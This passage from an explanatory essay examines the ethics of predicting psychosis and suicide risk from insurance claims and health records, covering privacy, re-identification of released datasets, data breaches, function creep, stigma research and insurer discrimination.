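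But her permission could cover only what happened after the call. The company had already searched the boy's claims, scored him and flagged him, and it could not ask for permission without revealing that something was wrong. If his mother did not know that he was transgender, or was hostile to it, a few follow-up questions could have exposed him at home while he was already thinking about suicide. The call turned out well for this family, but the company could not have been sure from billing codes that it would.

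It would have been safer to contact the boy's own doctor or therapist first. The clinician could have asked him privately how he was, whether his mother knew and how he would like to involve her, and could have brought her in at once if he was in immediate danger. This would have taken longer, and it would have failed if he had no regular clinician or the clinician didn't respond. But the model estimates risk over 12 months, and Anthem's medical director said that the program could identify people about five months before an attempt. With that much warning, the company could usually wait a few days for a clinician to talk with the patient before anyone told a parent.

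## Privacy: what a prediction reveals and where it travels

Privacy depends on what people with a right to the data can learn from it and whom they tell, as well as on consent (whether a person agreed to a use of their data) and security (keeping out people who have no right to it). The insurer's call to the boy's mother would have raised a privacy question even if he had agreed to be scored and his file had been safe from hackers. An insurer could also get Nora's signature, encrypt her file and still show her score to a case manager who turns out to be her neighbour.

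### What a score adds to the record

Nora's doctor, her pharmacist and the emergency staff each learned something she expected them to, and none of them thought she was becoming psychotic. If a model forecasts psychosis from their records, she can't have disclosed that forecast, because she did not know it herself.

A score is also easier to pass on than the record behind it. To form a view of Nora from her file, someone has to interpret several pages of codes. Anyone can understand "high risk", and a colleague can paste the phrase into an email without the details that would show how weak the evidence is.

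A flag can expose a person's past as well as a guess about their future. A receptionist who noticed a veteran's flag could guess, often correctly, that the chart contained a recent suicide attempt or a psychiatric diagnosis. Because schizophrenia and bipolar disorder run in families, a forecast about Nora may also reveal something about her brother's or sister's risk, even if nobody has scored them.

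Old records also become more revealing as models improve. Researchers have published some suicide models in enough detail for other hospitals to run them. Someone who obtained insurance claims today could keep them for ten years and then score the patients with a better model. Patients therefore can't judge what a record will reveal later from what it reveals now.

### Whether a wrong prediction can violate privacy

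Most of these forecasts are wrong, and on one view a wrong forecast can't violate anyone's privacy, because privacy protects facts about a person. If an insurer wrongly predicts that a healthy 18-year-old will develop schizophrenia, it hasn't learned a fact about her. The mistake may still harm her, but on this view her complaint would be about accuracy rather than privacy.

The opposite view judges privacy by what the insurer did. In the earlier example, the model flagged 38 people who would receive a diagnosis and 1,977 who would not. If only true predictions counted, the insurer would have violated the privacy of the 38 but not that of the other 1,977, although it searched all their records in the same way and showed the results to the same staff. Nobody could tell who belonged to which group until the year was over.

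A wrong forecast can also force someone to reveal more private information. To convince her mother or a nurse that the forecast is mistaken, Nora might have to explain why she went to the emergency department or what she has been telling her counsellor.

The second view has some legal support. Courts in many American states recognise a privacy claim called "false light", for publicity that gives a seriously misleading picture of someone. The GDPR covers opinions and estimates about an identifiable person even when they are inaccurate, and gives the person a right to have inaccurate data corrected. That right is hard to apply to a risk score, because a score of 1.9% is not shown to be wrong if the person stays well.

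The second view seems better for risk scores, partly because a flag that is wrong about the future usually still reveals something true about the past. But inaccuracy and loss of privacy are separate harms, and reducing one can increase the other. A perfect model, for example, would raise no false alarms, but every flag would expose a real illness before the patient knew of it.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

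The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to judge these cases without first deciding which facts are secret. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that every social setting has norms about how information should move, and that people lose privacy when information moves in a way that breaks those norms. She calls respect for these norms *contextual integrity*. A description of an information flow must specify whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it passes.

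Changing any one of these elements can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Nora's doctor sends the code for insomnia to her insurer to get the bill paid, and few patients would object. If the insurer sent the same code to her school, it would reach the wrong recipient, though the information would be no more sensitive. If the insurer keeps the code and uses it to forecast psychosis, the kind of information and the terms both change, even though the recipient is the same.

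Psychiatric forecasts are too new to have settled norms, and even established norms can be bad. In the middle of the twentieth century, many doctors told a patient's relatives about a cancer and kept it from the patient. Nissenbaum responds to these problems by comparing a new practice with the old one, asking whose interests each serves and whether it advances the purposes of the setting. By that test, giving a clinician a patient's suicide risk score just before an appointment is fairly easy to defend, since noticing such risk is part of the clinician's job. Outreach by an insurer is harder to judge because insurers increasingly manage care, but many members know theirs only as the company that pays the bills.

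### What de-identification removes

Organisations that share records for training usually answer privacy concerns by noting that they have removed the names. HIPAA provides two ways to de-identify a record. If an organisation does not know that the remaining information could identify someone, it can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most locations smaller than a state and every part of a date except the year. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small.

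Prediction depends heavily on timing, so the first method removes much of the information a model uses. The Mental Health Research Network, for example, used separate inputs for the past 90 days and the past year. HIPAA also lets organisations share a "limited data set" for research. This can keep full dates and postcodes, but the recipient has to sign an agreement and the records still count as protected health information.

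Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The law does not set out a list of identifiers. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that records in which a code replaces the name may be personal data for the organisation that holds the key, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. Whether coded records are personal data for a recipient therefore depends on what else the recipient knows, and an insurer or employer may know a good deal about the people in them.

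A long medical history is hard to disguise because it contains so many events. Thousands of people share Nora's birth year and sex, but far fewer also visited a doctor for insomnia in March, started an antidepressant in April and went to an emergency department in May. A classmate who knew the date of the emergency visit and one other fact might be able to pick out her record and read the rest of it.

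Each linked source adds facts that could identify a person. *Big data for bipolar disorder* lists a study that linked records from Connecticut's mental health system to criminal justice records for 25,133 adults. Researchers can use such links to study questions about poverty and illness that neither source could answer alone, but someone who knows about a person's arrest can also use them to find that person's diagnosis.

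### Australia's released claims data

In August 2016 the Australian health department put the billing records of about 2.9 million people online, a tenth of the population. The records covered publicly funded medical services and prescriptions from 1984 to 2014. The department had replaced identity numbers with codes, removed some rare events and shifted every date at random by up to two weeks.

In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) tested whether these measures worked. The University of Melbourne team had already broken the code that hid the doctors' identities, and the department had taken the data offline in response. The researchers then tried to identify patients without breaking any code, by matching the records with public facts.

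Teague first searched for her own record. The data contained 17,310 women with her year of birth. Adding the years in which two of her children were born cut this to 59, and adding her state left 23. None of these matched the children's exact birthdays, even after she allowed for the shifted dates, so she was not in the sample. If she had been, information that often appears on a Wikipedia page would have been enough to find her.

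The team then read news stories and online biographies of politicians, athletes and other public figures. They used the births, injuries and operations they found to run 43 searches, seven of which matched exactly one record. One of those seven records fitted a football team captain's injuries, year of birth and moves between states.

A unique match can be wrong, because the real person may be among the 90% of Australians outside the sample. Using separate national billing statistics, the researchers estimated that three or four of the seven matches were correct. They had also been fairly confident that one record belonged to a politician who had had tuberculosis, but the statistics showed four tests for the disease in the same state, month and age group, and the record turned out to be someone else's. A less careful employer or journalist could attribute one person's psychiatric history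 to another.

Many women remained unique in the sample by their pattern of childbirths alone even when the dates were blurred further. There were more than 55,000 such women with dates shifted by up to 14 days, about 30,000 with shifts of up to 28 days, and more than 9,000 with shifts of up to 90 days. A three-month shift would also ruin the data for many studies of pregnancy and for any model that needs to know what happened in the past 90 days.

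Culnane and colleagues showed how a health insurer could identify people on a large scale, though they did not try to do so themselves. The released data included the price of every service, so an insurer could add up each patient's bills for a year and look for the same total among its own customers. Of 2.1 million patients with records in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a unique total of government benefits. The researchers point out that an insurer could use such matches to follow former customers for decades or learn of treatment it had never paid for.

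The team's later paper, *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), reports that the Australian privacy regulator nevertheless found the patients "not reasonably identifiable" under the law. The attorney general tried and failed to make re-identification a crime. Such a law might have deterred some people, but it would have done nothing about the copies others had already downloaded, and it could have discouraged the researchers who found the problem.

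### UK Biobank in 2026

UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic and health data on 500,000 British volunteers. Unlike Australia, which published its data deliberately, the charity gives data only to approved researchers. In March 2026 the Guardian reported that some of those researchers had accidentally posted parts of the data online with their computer code. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants. Rocher and Morley write in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that the charity had issued at least 80 legal notices to get such material removed.

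The newspaper also tested whether it could identify a person in the data. A volunteer gave a reporter her month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, and the reporter used them to find her hospital diagnoses, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

The charity's chief executive, Sir Rory Collins, disputed that this exposed a failure. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026), he told participants that there was no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified". The volunteer had supplied the matching facts herself, and a stranger would need similar information from another source, so the risk from someone who knows nothing about a participant is probably low. But the campaign group medConfidential replies in *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* (2026) that everyone has met people who know something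 about their health. For psychiatric records, identification by an acquaintance is the more important risk, because a former partner or a manager may well remember when someone had an operation and is far more likely than a stranger to want to read the rest.

In April the charity learned that sellers were advertising its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026), Ian Murray told Parliament that at least one of three datasets appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The data contained no names or addresses. It did include month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and mental health, according to the charity's own list of what was on offer, which medConfidential quotes in *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026).

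UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's findings in June. In one case a postgraduate had used a colleague's login to export the data, and in another a temporary employee had done much the same. Nobody had broken into UK Biobank's systems. The committee believed that nobody had bought the data, but acknowledged having little opportunity to verify the facts independently.

It also found that until August 2024 the charity had let about 1,500 institutions download data to their own computers, and that about 700 of them had not confirmed deleting it. The committee also warned that someone might be able to prompt an AI model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. That warning applies to prediction models generally, so a hospital that shares a trained model might also be sharing some of its patients' data.

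UK Biobank closed its research platform after the discovery. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November that an outside security company had approved the platform and that the charity was waiting for official permission to reopen it in stages. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a 16 December briefing on the staged reopening.

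Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that the wrong in this case was moving the data beyond the arrangements promised to participants, not sharing it or involving companies or foreign researchers. This fits Nissenbaum's account well. The volunteers had agreed that scientists around the world could study their records. A sale on a shopping site changed both the recipients and the terms, and would have done so even if no buyer could identify anyone.

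### When criminals use the records

A hacker copied the patient database of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, including therapists' notes on about 33,000 people. In October 2020, after the company refused to pay a ransom, the hacker posted the records of about 300 patients online. The hacker then emailed thousands of patients, demanding €200 in bitcoin, rising to €500 if they delayed, and threatening to publish what they had told their therapists. In April 2024 a Finnish court convicted a man of the crimes and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison, and he appealed.

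Insurance claims contain much less detail, but criminals have exploited them too. In October 2022 hackers stole data on 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, one of Australia's largest health insurers, including health claims for about 480,000 people. When Medibank refused to pay a ransom, the hackers published the data in batches sorted by type of treatment, with separate lists of people treated for addiction and for mental illness. In June 2024 the Australian privacy regulator sued the company, alleging that it had failed to take reasonable steps to protect the data.

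The Medibank hackers had to search the diagnosis codes to decide whom to expose. With a stolen list of flagged members, hackers could skip that search. The list would also include people like Nora, who had never had a diagnosis of severe mental illness. Storing psychiatric risk scores is therefore more dangerous than storing the bills alone, even if the insurer protects both equally well.

In February 2024, a larger theft at Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of the American health system, affected about 190 million people. The stolen data included diagnoses and medications for some of them. There is less evidence that criminals singled out psychiatric patients in this theft. The UK Biobank listings also put mental health data at risk in 2026, but there is no known case of anyone using it against a participant.

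### Function creep

Data sharing is often hardest to prevent when an organisation permits it. In *Crossing the Line* (2014), Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, investigated why American border officers had turned away Canadians with a history of mental illness. Toronto's police had been entering every attempted suicide they attended in a national police database, which the border officers could search. Records of emergency calls for help later stopped some people from travelling. This is the closest precedent for what might happen if an organisation let a suicide flag leave the health system.

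Two recent American cases show how quickly a government can find new purposes for health data. Both involve the kinds of records that prediction models use, though neither was a psychiatric screening programme.

In April 2025 Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), outlined a plan to combine records from federal programs, insurers, pharmacies and wearable devices for research on autism, a developmental condition. The health department later denied reports that the government was creating a registry of autistic people. In May the NIH and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid announced a platform to link claims, health records and data from wearable devices, starting with enrollees who had an autism diagnosis. In September the NIH awarded about $50 million to 13 autism research projects. The agencies' progress on the platform is less clear.

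Researchers often use insurance claims this way, and much of their work is valuable. People were alarmed partly because of who would receive the data. Days before Bhattacharya's announcement, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had said that autistic children would never pay taxes or hold a job, though he later said he had meant those most severely affected. Some families who might have trusted a university with the same records had reason to worry about what this government would do with them.

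In the second case, the health department began giving Medicaid data in 2025 to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*, people who enrolled had been told explicitly that officials would not use their information for immigration enforcement. A group of states sued in July 2025, and the Oregon Department of Justice's *Improper Sharing of Medicaid Data with ICE* records that a judge temporarily stopped the transfers in August.

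In December the same judge, Vince Chhabria, allowed some of the Medicaid data sharing with ICE to resume. The Bangor Daily News article *ICE using Medicaid to find immigrants* (2026) reports that ICE could obtain addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and immigration status. In the states that had sued, it could not collect data on citizens or lawful permanent residents, or collect sensitive health information. The court set no limits for the other 28 states.

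Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, reported in July that Medicaid officials had improperly given ICE data on millions of people despite those limits, according to court filings, and that ICE had passed the data to Palantir, which also supplies the NHS with software. On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have data on immigrants with valid visas either, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*.

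The December ruling separated basic contact details from sensitive health information. On Nissenbaum's account, that distinction overlooks why people shared their details and who receives them. Although addresses are rarely secret, enrollees gave theirs to a health program to get care, on the understanding that immigration officers would not receive them. Those officers could use the addresses to deport enrollees. For many families, that would matter more than the exposure of a diagnosis.

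If immigrants and their relatives avoid clinics, as the Economic Policy Institute warns they may, their records will contain less information and prediction models will estimate their risk less reliably.

Britain's case is milder. The government now allows wider use of the Covid GP records, so UK Biobank can receive its volunteers' records for general research. This is consistent with the volunteers' agreement to let the charity follow their health through their records. But medConfidential reports that officials told practices to take no action, so some practice websites still carried a promise after the rules changed that the records were for pandemic use only. That promise would have misinformed patients who read it about how the government could use their records.

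Rocher and Morley report that about 1.5 million people opted out of care.data, a planned central database of English GP records, before the government abandoned it in 2016. They also note that minority ethnic groups are among the least willing to share data and the most likely to suffer from poorly targeted models. Broken promises about data may therefore make future models even less accurate for these groups.

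### Risk maps and harm to groups

Most of these cases involve records about individuals, but Liu and colleagues also proposed a use that would name nobody. Claims and hospital records usually include a postcode or county, so their model could produce "high resolution" maps of areas with a high risk of severe mental illness, which governments and health systems could use to direct care. The researchers added that records often contain race and type of employer, which could help find groups in urgent need, but their paper does not discuss privacy.

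Such a map could help a county choose a neglected area for a new clinic without phoning anyone about a frightening prediction. But the model's error rates make it doubtful that the map would find the right areas.

Suppose a district has 1,000 18-year-olds and the same rate of new diagnoses as the Aetna sample, 0.67%. The model would flag about 202 of them, and only four of those would be diagnosed within the year. In a second district of the same size with twice the true risk, it would flag two or three more, while chance alone could easily change the total by a dozen.

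Suppose the second district had an ordinary level of risk, but its doctors diagnosed anxiety more readily, so that the model wrongly flagged 25% of healthy teenagers instead of 19.9%. The district would have about 252 flags and would stand out on the map. A poor district with few doctors might appear safe because fewer diagnoses were recorded there. Mapping average scores instead of flags would not fix this, because the scores depend on the same records. A county that followed the map could send help to places that already had more of it.

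The map could also harm residents whom the model never scored. A landlord, lender or employer who saw it might treat everyone from a marked district as a risk, including people who had never seen a psychiatrist. In the 1930s a US federal agency graded city neighbourhoods for lending risk and marked many Black neighbourhoods as hazardous, regardless of the finances of the families who lived there. HIPAA and the GDPR offer little protection against this harm because they cover information about identifiable people, and a district's average usually doesn't identify anyone. Opting out would not protect residents either, because their neighbours' records would still produce the map.

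The Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, suffered a similar harm from research on their blood samples. In the early 1990s, members gave blood to Arizona State University researchers for what they understood to be a study of diabetes, which was common in the tribe. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. The consent form had mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders", so the university could argue that members had agreed. But the work linked the whole tribe, including members who had given no blood, with a stigmatised illness. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the samples.

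In small areas, the risk to individuals returns as well. In a village with twenty 18-year-olds, the model would flag about four. Neighbours who saw that number might well think they knew which four, and could be wrong about all of them.

A health department that wants to know where to open a clinic has simpler measures than predictions about individuals. Counts of existing diagnoses would, like those predictions, miss people who can't see a doctor, but emergency admissions and waiting times would help to show where care is lacking.

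## Stigma: what the label does to the person

Neighbours who think they know which teenagers a model has flagged may think less of those teenagers, even if they never act on it. The teenagers may also come to think less of themselves. Both reactions are forms of stigma, the discredit that a society attaches to certain characteristics.

*Public stigma* is what other people believe and feel about a group, such as the belief that people with schizophrenia are dangerous. *Self-stigma* is a person's acceptance of such beliefs about a group someone has put them in. *Structural stigma* consists of laws, budgets and routines that leave a group worse off, even if nobody who applies them is prejudiced. For example, a health system may fund psychiatric wards less well than other wards with equal needs.

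Discrimination is an act, such as withdrawing a job offer. Some researchers count it as part of stigma. *Internalized Stigma, Insight, Social Anxiety and Quality of Life in First-Episode Psychosis* (2026), for instance, follows the psychiatrist Graham Thornicroft, who divided stigma into ignorance, prejudice and discrimination. Keeping discrimination separate is more useful, because a law can forbid an act but not a belief. Stigma and discrimination can also occur without each other. An insurer might turn Nora down purely to save money, and a teacher might fear her but treat her fairly.

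### How a flag could harm without discrimination

Suppose a nurse phones Nora and explains that her records suggest a high risk of psychosis. Nora takes the risk for a certainty and starts to apply what she has heard about people with schizophrenia to herself. She gives up her plan to study in another city, and stops telling her doctor about her bad nights in case the doctor writes them down. Being flagged has harmed her, even though everyone has treated her kindly.

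Each of these steps could go differently. Nora might not believe the nurse, or might not share the stereotypes. She might also look after herself better and see her doctor more often. The best evidence comes from clinics for young people at *clinical high risk* of psychosis. Most of these patients have the mild or brief symptoms that prevention trials screen for, such as an unfounded feeling of being watched. Clinicians usually tell them about the risk after an interview.

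### The label, the symptoms and the diagnosis

A young person at one of these clinics might feel ashamed of the symptoms, the risk label or an earlier diagnosis such as depression. In *Parsing stigma's relationship with the psychosocial functioning of youth*, Yang, Grivel and colleagues (2025) separated the label from the symptoms by asking the same questions about each. They recruited 150 people aged 12 to 35 at clinics in Boston, New York and Portland, Maine. The main analysis covered the 113 who thought they were at risk of psychosis or recalled someone telling them so.

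| Average score (possible range) | About symptoms | About the risk label |
|---|---|---|
| Shame (3 to 12) | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Secrecy (0 to 5) | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Unfair treatment by others (5 to 25) | 10.0 | 9.7 |

Participants were more ashamed of their symptoms but more secretive about the label. The difference in unfair treatment was not statistically significant.

The researchers then tested whether stigma about symptoms or about the label was linked to self-esteem, quality of life and lost relationships. After they adjusted for symptom severity, nine links were significant, and eight involved stigma about symptoms. One of the eight was favourable, in that people who kept their symptoms to themselves were more satisfied with their health. Yang and colleagues suggest that secrecy can protect a teenager from bullying. The only significant link involving the label was that people who reported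 more unfair treatment because of it had lower self-esteem.

These results don't show that a risk label is harmless. Most participants had received it less than a month earlier, so it had little time to affect their lives. The comparison was also uneven, because the questions about symptoms could cover depression and anxiety as well as early signs of psychosis, while the other questions covered a single label. Most importantly, a healthy person whom a records model flags by mistake has no psychotic symptoms, so any stigma connected with psychosis would come from the label, though she may also be embarrassed about the ordinary problems in her file.

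Earlier diagnoses can matter more than the risk label. In *Impact of “Psychosis Risk” Identification* (Yang, Woodberry and colleagues, 2019), 148 young people at the same clinics named the condition that had most affected how they saw themselves. About 68% chose depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder, and 28% chose psychosis or schizophrenia. The odds of choosing psychosis or schizophrenia were about nine times as high among people who thought they were at risk, and four times as high among those who had been told they were. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals of 2 to 39 and 1 to 15, but they suggest that people's own beliefs matter as well as what others tell them.

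A diagnosis of psychosis is in some ways a heavier burden than a risk label. *I Didn't Want the Psychotic Thing to Get Out to Anyone* (2024) describes how adolescents with psychosis chose whom to tell, watched how people reacted and changed their approach. But a diagnosis also gives a patient an explanation and access to treatment. A risk label may bring much of the same public stigma without either benefit. According to Yang and colleagues, in studies of public attitudes, labels for psychosis risk provoked about as much fear and desire for distance as the word "schizophrenia".

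### When clinicians break the news

For *Emotional and stigma-related experiences relative to being told one is at risk*, Woodberry, Powers and colleagues (2021) interviewed 54 young people before and after clinicians told them about their risk, with an average of 19 days between interviews. Thirty had already heard about it from someone else.

Negative feelings about the risk eased between the interviews, just as much for people hearing the news for the first time as for the others. Thirty of the 54 made only positive comments about how it felt to get the information. But 31 made only negative comments about how it would affect the way they saw themselves or were seen by others, so at least seven people did both. One was glad to "have a word for it" but worried about ending up in the "crazy category". About two-thirds thought it better not to tell other people, both before and after the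 conversation.

The study had no comparison group, and feelings improved more when the gap between interviews was longer, so some of the distress may have faded by itself. At the first interview, participants who had never considered the risk had to imagine how they would feel about it, and people may expect bad news to feel worse than it does. The question also combined people's views of themselves with their expectations of others, so we can't tell from the 31 negative answers how much self-stigma there was.

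The two studies by Yang's group and the one by Woodberry and colleagues come from the same research project, so they do not independently confirm one another. The wider literature is also mixed. A systematic review led by Colizzi (2020), *Should we be concerned about stigma and discrimination in people at risk*, found that studies linked the label equally to positive effects, such as relief, and negative ones, such as loss of status. A 2024 review, *Stigma of ultra-high risk for psychosis*, described the extent and impact of this stigma as still under debate.

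### People who never asked

The findings of relief may not apply to people flagged from their records. The young people at these clinics had sought help, and someone who has been hearing whispers for months may be relieved to learn that clinicians recognise the experience and can offer support. A teenager who has noticed nothing wrong has no such worry to relieve when an insurer phones. The clinics' staff also explained the risk in person and adapted the conversation to each patient, which a case manager with a long list of calls might not do.

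The closest evidence about such people comes from two experiments with psychology students in New Zealand. In the first, *The Impact and Desirability of News of Risk for Schizophrenia* (Alder, Young and colleagues, 2013), 114 students imagined a doctor telling them that they had a 10% chance of being diagnosed with an illness within ten years. They expected news about schizophrenia to be about as bad as news about cancer, and worse than news about diabetes or depression. Those who expected more stigma from schizophrenia also expected to take the news harder.

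The second experiment used a rigged saliva test. The researchers told students that they had a harmless enzyme deficiency, and told most of them that it was linked to a tenfold increase in the risk of schizophrenia, cancer or depression. A control group heard only about the deficiency. About 25 minutes later, the groups did not differ in mood or in cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress. After the researchers revealed the deception, students in the three risk groups recalled more distress than the control group, but those told about schizophrenia recalled no more than the other two groups. One student was disappointed because she had wanted to tell people that she was at risk of schizophrenia.

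The results are only partly reassuring. The students had no time to lose sleep over the news or tell their parents, and for ethical reasons the researchers excluded those with a history of mental disorder, who are among the people a records model is most likely to flag. Alder and colleagues note that distress after genetic screening usually fades within a month. But a positive result for Huntington's disease has predicted suicidal behaviour and psychiatric admissions over the following year, even though people generally choose to take that test.

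### From a risk to a fate

Telling people about a risk doesn't ensure they believe it. About a quarter of the 150 people in the 2025 study neither thought they were at risk of psychosis nor recalled anyone telling them so. In the study by Woodberry and colleagues, five of the 30 people who had already heard about their risk did not think they were at risk, while eight of the 24 who had not heard thought they were.

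People who do believe a forecast may trust it too much. The New Zealand students rated psychological screening for schizophrenia risk as better than moderately accurate, and as more accurate than a biological test for cancer risk. If Nora trusted her flag that much, she would greatly overestimate her risk, because the flag is wrong for about 52 of every 53 people who receive it.

It is much less certain that people then change their lives. Colizzi's review associates stigma with a higher chance of developing psychosis, which would fit a self-fulfilling prophecy. But people with worse symptoms are likely to experience more stigma and also more likely to become ill, so stigma may not be the cause. No study appears to have followed people flagged from records to see whether they gave up a course, a job or a relationship.

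Adults might make such changes for children. *Presymptomatic Screening for Risks to Children's Mental Health* (Jansen, Mulder and Boekhold, 2025) reports on focus groups in six European countries with 34 professionals who worked on child mental health in clinics, education or policy. They discussed screening healthy children before they had symptoms, and stigma came up in every group. Participants feared that classmates might bully a child with a known risk, and that parents and teachers might expect the child to learn less.

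A German participant described a child who keeps going back to the psychiatrist to find out whether the illness has "broken out". A participant in Slovenia imagined a teenager who decides that psychosis is coming anyway and stops going to school. Many participants also thought that parents would treat a biological test result as a hard fact, but not the result of a questionnaire. People could place the same undue trust in a computer's risk score, although the groups did not discuss one.

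The professionals also saw benefits. For example, a child at risk of attention problems could have a more structured day from an early age, and a good conversation about the results could teach parents what children need. Some preferred to offer parenting courses and better schools to everyone, which would not single anyone out. The focus groups can identify possible harms, but they can't show how often those harms occur. Jansen and colleagues did not require participants to have any experience of screening, and did not recruit parents or children.

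### Staying away from care

Participants in the focus groups also expected some families to hide information or refuse screening for fear of stigma. There is good evidence that stigma in general discourages people from seeking help. In 2015 Clement and colleagues reviewed 144 studies with about 90,000 participants and found a small to moderate association between stigma and seeking less help. Worry about other people finding out was the most common barrier related to stigma.

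Similar problems arise in the early stages of psychosis. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, describes a review in which relatives often avoided services because they feared others would label their loved one "mad". Some young people felt "not normal" after contact with health professionals. Colizzi's review also links stigma among people at risk to dropping out of care.

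Some of the clearest evidence on the narrower fear of what goes into a record comes from pilots, who can lose their licence to fly over a diagnosis. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 American pilots, and 56% reported having avoided health care in some way because they feared losing their medical certificate. Most people have less to lose from a diagnosis, so the share among insurance members is probably much lower. But the survey shows that people will hide health problems when they expect a record to count against them.

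People with mental illness are still often willing to share their records. *Views on sharing mental health data for research purposes* (Watson, Fletcher-Watson and Kirkham, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people in Britain whose conditions included depression, schizophrenia and addiction. Most were positive about research that might spare others what they had been through. They also feared prejudiced researchers, data leaks and the loss of insurance or work. One woman's worst case was that her former husband would obtain her records and seek sole custody of their daughter.

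The sample leaned towards people who already supported sharing. The 12 participants came from an earlier survey of about 1,500 people, roughly 90% of whom said they would share their mental health data for research. Only two of the 12 had answered no, and 11 had been to university. They were also discussing research, and might have felt differently about a prediction score that leads to a phone call.

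No study appears to have measured whether patients see their doctors less, or tell them less, once they learn that a prediction program scores their records. The first experiment with the New Zealand students offers a hint, since 81% wanted to know their risk of schizophrenia but only 11% accepted a free and confidential screening appointment. Some may have been afraid of the answer, and others may not have wanted to spend the time.

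### A label the person never sees

Self-stigma requires a person to know about the label, but public stigma can affect someone who doesn't. If Nora's doctor can see a flag that Nora has never heard of, it may change how the doctor interprets what Nora says.

In *diagnostic overshadowing*, clinicians wrongly attribute a physical symptom to mental illness, so the patient gets the right care late or not at all. Watson and colleagues interviewed someone who expected that, if they went to an emergency department with dreadful stomach pains, staff would not take them seriously after seeing a long history of psychiatric care on the screen. An experiment by Graber and colleagues in 2000 supports this fear. They asked family doctors to assess written descriptions of patients with severe headache or abdominal pain, and the doctors thought serious illness less likely when the description included a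 history of depression.

A flag could make this mistake more likely for Nora. Insomnia, anxiety and a racing heart are common signs of an overactive thyroid. If that is what she has, the model has calculated a psychiatric risk score from the symptoms of a physical illness. When she returns to the emergency department in the autumn, a doctor might take the flag as independent evidence that her problem is psychiatric. But the flag is based on visits the doctor can already see in her file, so the doctor would be counting the same evidence twice. Even if the 1.9% risk of psychosis is accurate, it explains almost nothing about her racing heart.

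No published study appears to have tested whether a risk flag has the same effect as a diagnosis. A flag may add little, since the panic attack in Nora's file could mislead a doctor without it. A flag can also make clinicians more attentive, as the pop-up alerts at Vanderbilt did by prompting more questions about suicide. However, a patient who suspects that a diagnosis has biased a doctor can object or see someone else, which Nora can't do if she doesn't know about the flag.

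### Framing and available help

Doukas, Galanis and colleagues (2026), in *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry*, argue that risk prediction can raise or lower stigma, depending on who is told, how they are told and whether useful help follows. A biological explanation, for example, may relieve people of blame but also convince them that they can't escape the illness. Only eight of the review's 62 sources were original empirical studies, and most of the others were reviews and conceptual articles. Its conclusion is so far more a reasoned judgment than an empirical finding, but it is consistent with the relief that Woodberry and colleagues found at clinics with specialist staff.

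Some studies have directly tested how framing affects stigma. Yang and colleagues cite one in which young adults were less inclined to keep their distance from people at high risk after learning how many of them develop psychosis (about a quarter within three years). In *Can the stigmatizing risks of the 'at-risk' state be reduced*, Koren, Radin-Gilboa and colleagues (2018) proposed a gentler name, pointing out that doctors speak of a "high-risk pregnancy", not a "miscarriage risk syndrome". They tested the idea in two pilot studies and described the results as promising. In one of the studies, 125 members of the public read about an adolescent with early symptoms.

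A call about a person's risk is supposed to lead to help, which better wording can't provide. Doukas and colleagues think the case for routinely telling people about a risk is much weaker when no effective treatment exists. Doctors have no proven way to prevent psychosis, so this counts against routine calls about psychosis more than against calls about suicide.

An insurer could instead leave out the label. A nurse could tell Nora that she seems to have had a difficult few months and offer her an appointment, which might help even if the forecast is wrong. But Nora would accept or refuse without knowing what her insurer had predicted.

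## Discrimination by insurers

An insurer could use a psychiatric prediction to offer Nora help, as Elevance does. But the insurer that offers her an appointment would also pay for it, and it could use the same prediction to spend less on her. It could refuse to cover her or charge her more during *underwriting*, when an insurer decides whether to cover a person, on what terms and at what price. Once she was a member, it could limit care that her policy already covered by disputing whether she needed it.

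One company may hold the data for all of these uses. In May 2026 the Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Report on the Limited Scope Market Conduct Examination of UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company* listed seven firms that help the insurer decide whether care is medically necessary. Six belonged to the same corporate group. One managed prescriptions, another analysed claims, and a third processed mental health claims and reviewed mental health care. This can help patients, because a case manager who can see pharmacy claims may notice that someone has stopped taking a medicine and call to help. But the same claims can also lead to a dispute about cost, and the patient has no say in how they are used.

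### What the law forbids

Before 2014, health insurers in most American states could turn down individual applicants because of their medical history. In 2008 BusinessWeek reported that Humana had refused a Louisiana couple after buying a report on their prescriptions. The wife had taken an antidepressant, which she said was to help her sleep.

The Affordable Care Act ended this practice for most health insurance. Insurers that sell to individuals and small employers must now accept every applicant, and can vary the price only by age, location, tobacco use and family size. Federal law also bars health plans from using a person's medical history or past claims to decide eligibility or price. The law does not mention predictions, but making a prediction from past claims is a way of using them, so a health insurer that refused Nora because of such a prediction would almost certainly break the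 law.

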